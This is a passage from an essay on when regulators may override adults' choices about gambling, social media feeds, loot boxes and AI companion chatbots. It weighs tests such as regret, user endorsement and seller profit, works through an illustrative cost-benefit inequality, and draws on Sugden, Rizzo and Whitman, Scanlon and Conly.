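The evidence suggests four tests for deciding in which of these cases to override adults' choices: whether users regret the choice, whether the product influences them in a way they would not endorse, whether the seller profits from their mistakes, and whether milder measures have failed. The table below leaves out children, whose choices people override for other reasons.

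| Case | Users regret it | Works without their endorsement | Seller profits from the mistake | Milder measures failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | Some heavy players do | Yes for disguised losses, unclear for speed | Yes | Partly |
| Phone betting | Slightly | Perhaps for parlays | Yes | Yes |
| Self-exclusion | Yes | Depends on the game | Yes, if a company takes the bet anyway | Probably, by the time people join |
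| Social media feeds | Yes, mildly | Yes for people who want autoplay off | Yes | No |
| Loot boxes | Unknown | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| AI companions | Unknown | Yes for guilt-inducing goodbyes | Probably | Hardly anyone has tried them |

People can easily claim regret, but it is hard to measure. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, would treat a remark like Ruth's on Sundays as weaker evidence than the decision of a worker who tends to drink his wages to walk home by a route that avoids the bar. By that standard, joining a self-exclusion register for gambling shows regret, but grumbling about a phone does not. Researchers should also look for regret before a match, since nearly everybody who loses a bet wishes afterwards that they had not placed it.

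Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, distinguishes two groups that supporters of nudges tend to treat as one. At a dinner party, Richard Thaler took away a bowl of cashew nuts that his guests were eating too fast, and they thanked him because they had wanted to stop even while eating. But Thaler and Sunstein also want to nudge people like Bill, who has eaten fatty food for years and thinks his diet is sensible. Sugden argues that we cannot say Bill wants a nudge, because he doesn't believe he is making a mistake. Ruth on her phone at midnight resembles the guests. A bettor who expects to break even resembles Bill, so a government that taxes his bets should admit that it is acting on its own view of what they cost him.

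Sunstein (2024) replies that people in many countries do, in at least one sense, want nudges towards healthy living. But people who approve of a policy may be thinking of their neighbours rather than themselves.

The endorsement test is more precise because it can single out one feature of a product. Hardly anyone would ask for a slot machine that plays a fanfare when they lose, or a chatbot that acts hurt when they leave. But the test doesn't measure harm, so a companion chatbot that delays Ruth's bedtime by 82 seconds fails it as clearly as a weighted reel that helps empty her savings account.

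Many sellers profit from their customers' mistakes, so such profit alone is not a strong reason to override people's choices. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found in 2006 that American gym members on monthly contracts paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought passes at $10 a visit. The gyms profited from their members' optimism about how often they would exercise, but this is not generally seen as a reason to close them. Such profits do give reason to doubt that companies will correct their customers' mistakes voluntarily.

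The failure of a milder measure is a better reason for a stronger one when people remain mistaken than when they only keep behaving as before. Adults who ignore an optional limit may simply be content, but the sports bettors who saw their past losses kept making overly optimistic forecasts.

### The condition for asymmetric paternalism

None of these tests weighs the benefit of a rule against its cost to people who are making no mistake. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a condition that does. They wanted rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and cost everyone else little or nothing, which they called asymmetric paternalism. A rule passes if:

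*pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0*

Here *p* is the share of customers who make the mistake, *B* is the rule's average benefit to them, and *C* is its average cost to the other customers. *I* is the cost of running the rule, and *ΔΠ* is the change in companies' profits, which is usually negative for a restriction. In the invented example below, 5% of an online casino's customers lose more than they would choose to if they were calm and informed. All amounts are monthly, and *I* and *ΔΠ* are averages per customer.

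| | Stake cap | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *B* | £200 | £300 |
| *C* | £1 | £15 |
| *I* | £0.50 | £1 |
| *ΔΠ* | −£7 | −£12 |
| Total | 10 − 0.95 − 0.50 − 7 = **+£1.55** | 15 − 14.25 − 1 − 12 = **−£12.25** |

The cap passes because most customers never stake enough to notice it. The ban fails because it takes £15 of enjoyment a month from each contented customer, and it would narrowly fail even if profits did not count. But it would pass by £2.75 if it were worth £600 a month to each person in trouble instead of £300, and few people could value avoiding bankruptcy to within a factor of two.

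In gambling, the company gains what the customer loses, so counting profits can cancel out much of the cap's benefit. Suppose that £140 of the £200 benefit is money that a customer in trouble no longer loses to the casino. If the casino's profits fall by the same amount, that loss of £7 per customer (0.05 × £140) cancels out the saving. The case for the cap then depends on the other £60, which is the value of avoiding lost sleep, debt collectors and quarrels at home. Without that £60, the total falls to −£1.45.

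There are two reasons to give the lost profits less weight. First, people who lose less at the casino will spend much of the money elsewhere, so other businesses gain. Second, few people would count a swindler's lost income as a cost of stopping the swindle, and profits from disguised losses are arguably similar, though profits from customers who knew the price are not.

### Whether many small pleasures can outweigh one person's ruin

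A rule can satisfy the inequality without being asymmetric, since a large enough *B* outweighs any *C*. Enough small costs can also outweigh any harm, however severe. Suppose a million people each get £2 of enjoyment a month from a fast game, and the game ruins 1,000 others, who each suffer harm worth £1,500 a month. The enjoyment adds up to £2 million a month and the harm to £1.5 million, so the inequality would not justify banning the game.

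The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a reason to reject such sums in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, equipment has fallen on a technician in a television station and is giving him painful shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought they should interrupt it however many people are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable to what the technician suffers.

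Yet people accept similar trade-offs elsewhere. A motorway speed limit of 70 miles an hour makes journeys slightly shorter but leads to deaths that a limit of 40 would prevent. Most drivers share both the risk and the benefit, though. A fast slot machine is more like the television station than the motorway, because gambling harm falls mainly on a minority whom the company could often identify from their play.

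The $20 billion a year that Americans lose through excess social media use consists largely of small losses. Someone who refuses to add up many small pleasures to outweigh one person's ruin can't then cite that total against the few people for whom an app is a lifeline. Scanlon's example also doesn't support a ban on betting, because his viewers miss 15 minutes of football, while Alan would lose the pastime that fills his evenings. A cap that costs him £1 a month is much closer to the viewers' loss.

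Korobkin (2009) argues in *Libertarian Welfarism* that paternalistic rules will always harm many people even if they help many others, because a government can't practically set a different rule for each person. A law must require airbags in every new car or in none. A betting app, however, could apply a lower limit only to customers who are chasing their losses, but somebody would then have to watch how every customer plays and decide what counts as chasing.

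### What a regulator would need to know

Rizzo and Whitman doubt that regulators could get the numbers for such a calculation. To improve people's lives by their own standards, a regulator would have to know what they truly prefer, how large each of their biases is and how the biases interact. It would also have to know how people already control themselves, whether a rule would weaken that control, and how all of this varies from person to person.

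Suppose Alan overrates his chances of winning but is also more afraid of losing than he would like to be. The two errors partly cancel, so a warning that corrects only his optimism could make him bet less than he really wants to. Or suppose Ruth leaves her bank card with her sister on match days. If a new law limits her losses to £500 a month, she may feel safe enough to take the card back and then lose more than before.

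Rizzo and Whitman cite a study by the economist Joel Waldfogel as evidence that outsiders choose badly. It found that people got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they had bought themselves than from gifts. If friends and relatives choose badly, an official who has never met you will probably do worse. But Rizzo and Whitman note that these purchases involved no trade-off between the present and the future, and that most showed their value quickly. A betting habit does involve that trade-off, and its value takes longer to judge. Friends choosing a present also lack the nightly record of behaviour that a betting company holds.

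The objection applies most strongly to finely tuned rules. Brown and colleagues' estimate of the best tax on sports bets nearly doubled when they assumed all bettors were equally biased. The objection applies much less to optional tools. Rizzo and Whitman say the only way to find out whether someone would benefit from a better method of self-control is to offer it and see whether they take it. Allcott and colleagues offered participants time limits, and most used them. Banning disguised losses requires even less knowledge, because a regulator can tell a loss from a win without knowing how much anybody should gamble.

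### Whether there is a true preference to find

Sugden doubts that there is always a true preference to know. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that many behavioural economists picture a rational person with consistent preferences inside each of us, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts that person's decisions. In one experiment, students who already owned a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but the data don't show which price is the mistake. Similarly, Ruth's wish on Sunday to bet less may be no more her true preference than her wish on Monday to bet.

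Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff, she has made a mistake, since nearly everybody would rather pay less for the same thing. Misjudging the cost of a bet is closer to this than to the puzzle about the mug, because how much the bettor loses on average is a matter of fact.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method that relies on such facts. They discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options and if a choice made without the misunderstanding contradicts it. Sugden describes one of Bernheim's examples in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*. Norma picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas. It contains pears, and she would have picked the red box, which contains apples, if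 she had looked inside both. Bernheim and Rangel would conclude that the red box is better for her. When two choices conflict and neither involves a misunderstanding, they keep both and don't say which option is better.

This method gives more weight to what people do when a slot machine shows their net losses than to what they do when it presents those losses as wins. It often gives no answer about a feed, because Ruth may understand the app well both when she sets a limit and when she scrolls past midnight. In a 2004 paper on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel went further and argued that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's forecasts of pleasure, so that a familiar cue can lead even a well-informed addict into a mistake. Applying this argument to Ruth would require evidence that feeds also disrupt those forecasts.

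Sugden objects that economists can be too quick to find a misunderstanding. An investment of £1,000 that earns 7% a year grows to £1,967 after ten years, but people who don't understand compound interest may value it differently depending on whether they are told the interest rate or the final payout. Bernheim and his co-authors treat the valuation based on the final payout as correct. Sugden regards the two descriptions as equally good, and thinks the economists are faulting ordinary people for not knowing the mathematics that economists know. His complaint is fair when people have no definite belief about the result, but the sports bettors did have one, and it was wrong on average.

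Thoma (2020) accepts much of Sugden's critique, but thinks the idea of considered preferences can survive it if they are what a person would conclude by reasoning well from her current concerns. *The econ within or the econ above* also defends the idea without assuming an inner rational person. Sugden answers that a person's concerns may change with her surroundings as easily as her choices do. How much this objection matters for Ruth depends on how steady her concerns are. If she has said every Sunday for a year that she wants to bet less, after wins as well as losses, and has given up money to do it, we can take her seriously without a theory of her inner self.

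Sugden would judge markets and rules by the opportunities they give people. A 30-year-old choosing a pension wants it to buy as much as possible, though she doesn't know whether she will spend it on a cruise, nursing care or stray dogs. He argues that having more options is likewise in people's interests, whatever they turn out to want. This is a good reason to give people an off switch for a technology rather than ban it.

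It is harder to reconcile with the fact that some people would pay to lose an option. Sugden replies in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that the wish to restrict oneself is less common than one of his critics supposed, which seems true of sports bettors but not of social media users. Using one option can also eliminate other options. Someone who loses £20,000 in a weekend can afford much less on Monday, so a person who cared only about her lifetime opportunities might welcome a loss limit. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025) add in *Taking psychology seriously* that people need certain abilities, as well as options, to have a sense of control over their actions.

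### Whether small rules grow into large ones

A harmless rule may still lead to harmful ones. In *Little Brother Is Watching You*, Rizzo and Whitman trace this danger to Thaler and Sunstein's practice of measuring freedom by how burdensome it is to reject the recommended option. Someone in a cafeteria has to pass the fruit to reach the cake, someone leaving a pension scheme has to fill in a form, and someone riding without a motorcycle helmet has to pay a fine. If these burdens differ only in degree, there is no obvious point at which to stop making the rules stricter.

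Each step can also make the next one easier. A government that already collects a $1 tax can collect $1.25 for almost the same administrative cost. Voters start to treat such taxes as normal, and politicians listen to campaigners who have just won. The people who promised to stop after the first step may be out of office by the second. Rizzo and Whitman say this makes stricter rules more likely but not inevitable, and that the risk is greater if policymakers share the biases of the people they regulate.

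Rizzo and Whitman expect rules to drift towards more control. Thaler, writing in Cato Unbound (2010), joked that they suffered from "nudgephobia", a fear of being pushed down a slope while standing on flat ground. The evidence from these cases is mixed. Britain cut stakes in betting shops, then restricted the design of online slots, then capped online stakes, though it isn't clear that one step caused the next. But a profitable industry can also push rules towards less control. Most American states have legalised sports betting since 2018, and California's legislators weakened their bill on AI companions before passing it.

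Giving people the facts and leaving them to choose is not always neutral, because the order of the facts can affect the choice. *For Your Own Good* (Lichtenberg, 2016) retells the story of Mrs Jones, a housekeeper who was offered a plea deal. Her lawyer explained the advantages of the deal and then the disadvantages, adding that "it wouldn't be total justice," and she was ready to refuse. A second lawyer covered the same considerations but ended with the disadvantages of a trial, and she accepted the deal.

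Some restrictions can be lifted by the adult they apply to and others can't, and telling them apart doesn't require measuring their burdens. She can turn autoplay back on, for example, but she can't lift a cap on gambling stakes. Legislators could require new evidence and a separate vote before replacing a restriction that she can lift with one that she can't.

### Officials' mistakes and the state's share of the money

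Officials make mistakes too. A minister who has just met a bereaved family may overestimate a rare danger, and one who faces an election may prefer a rule that looks good this year. Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, cites evidence that companies can manipulate people's beliefs. A company that wants a favourable rule may need to persuade only a few officials, which is cheaper than persuading millions of customers. Companies may also want rules that restrict their rivals. Licensed sportsbooks, for example, might want a state to restrict prediction markets.

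Governments often profit from gambling as well. Lawrence (2023) recounts in *Addiction and Liberty* that most American states' constitutions prohibited state lotteries throughout the nineteenth century and well into the twentieth. States later introduced them to raise revenue, which has turned out to come from their poorest residents. New York takes 51% of what mobile sportsbooks win from bettors, so when residents lose a dollar less, the state collects about 51 cents less.

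A tax meant to discourage betting creates the same conflict, because a government that taxes Ruth's mistakes earns more if she keeps making them. It could weaken this incentive by paying the money back to residents in equal shares, or by letting a body that gains nothing from the revenue set the rate. Governments don't always put revenue first, though. Norway's state gambling company, for example, phoned the customers who had lost the most to talk about their gambling.

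Sometimes users can decide for themselves whether they want protection. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* distinguishes making a choice from choosing whether to make it. If Ruth would rather not decide every evening whether to bet, she can join a self-exclusion register, and no official has to work out what she wants.

### Conly's defence of compulsion

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks this caution does too much harm. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people predictably defeat their own goals, and that leaving them to do so doesn't respect them. As Sunstein summarises her view, compulsion is acceptable when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the value of free choice doesn't automatically override that. She still judges measures by people's own long-term aims. She also requires that the measure work and that no more efficient one be available. On these grounds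 she would ban cigarettes. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes similarly complain that supporters of nudges describe people's serious mistakes and then recommend weak remedies.

Conly has a point that bans are more open than defaults, since people can see a ban and vote against the politicians who passed it, whereas few notice a default. Her argument is most convincing when hardly anyone wants what the rule removes, such as trans fats, which bakers can often replace without customers noticing, or the false fanfares on slot machines. It is less convincing for sports betting, because the bettors in Brown and colleagues' study valued their betting at more than their mistakes cost them. Conly's own comparison of costs and benefits would count against a ban for people like them. She also relies more than Sunstein does on officials estimating costs and benefits correctly, because people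 can escape a bad default much more easily than a bad ban.

### Regulating the seller instead of the buyer

Some rules avoid most of this dispute because they restrict how a company sells and leave customers free to buy. A law requiring butchers to use accurate scales isn't paternalistic towards their customers. Likewise, a ban on disguised losses leaves Alan free to gamble, and a ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes leaves Ruth free to chat for as long as she likes.

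Lawrence argues for a constitutional right to freedom from addiction, which would strengthen the case for laws against companies that try to addict people without their consent. The right would bind governments directly, so gamblers could use it to challenge a state lottery that causes addiction. Consent matters here because Alan may know a game is habit-forming and decide to play it anyway.

A rule aimed at the seller can still be paternalistic if it takes away something that a customer who understands the product wants, as a ban on making cigarettes does. By that test, Britain's ban on celebrating losses restrains only the seller, while its £5 cap also restrains some buyers. A ban on sending offers to people who have just lost heavily restrains almost only the seller, since those people may miss a free bet but can still open the app whenever they like.

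A seller may also have duties because of what it knows about a customer. In England it is an offence to knowingly sell alcohol to someone who is drunk. A barman has to judge by slurred speech, but an online casino can see from its records that a customer has tripled his stakes since midnight and is now using his third bank card. A law could require the casino to stop taking his bets until morning. This would override his choice for a few hours, on the soft paternalist ground that he is probably not choosing voluntarily.

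Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to stop a gambler. A casino that set its own threshold would have a reason to set it high, and a regulator's threshold would sometimes stop someone who could afford his losses and was enjoying himself. The regulator could publish the threshold, check how often each company applied it, and let customers ask for a higher one when they aren't gambling.
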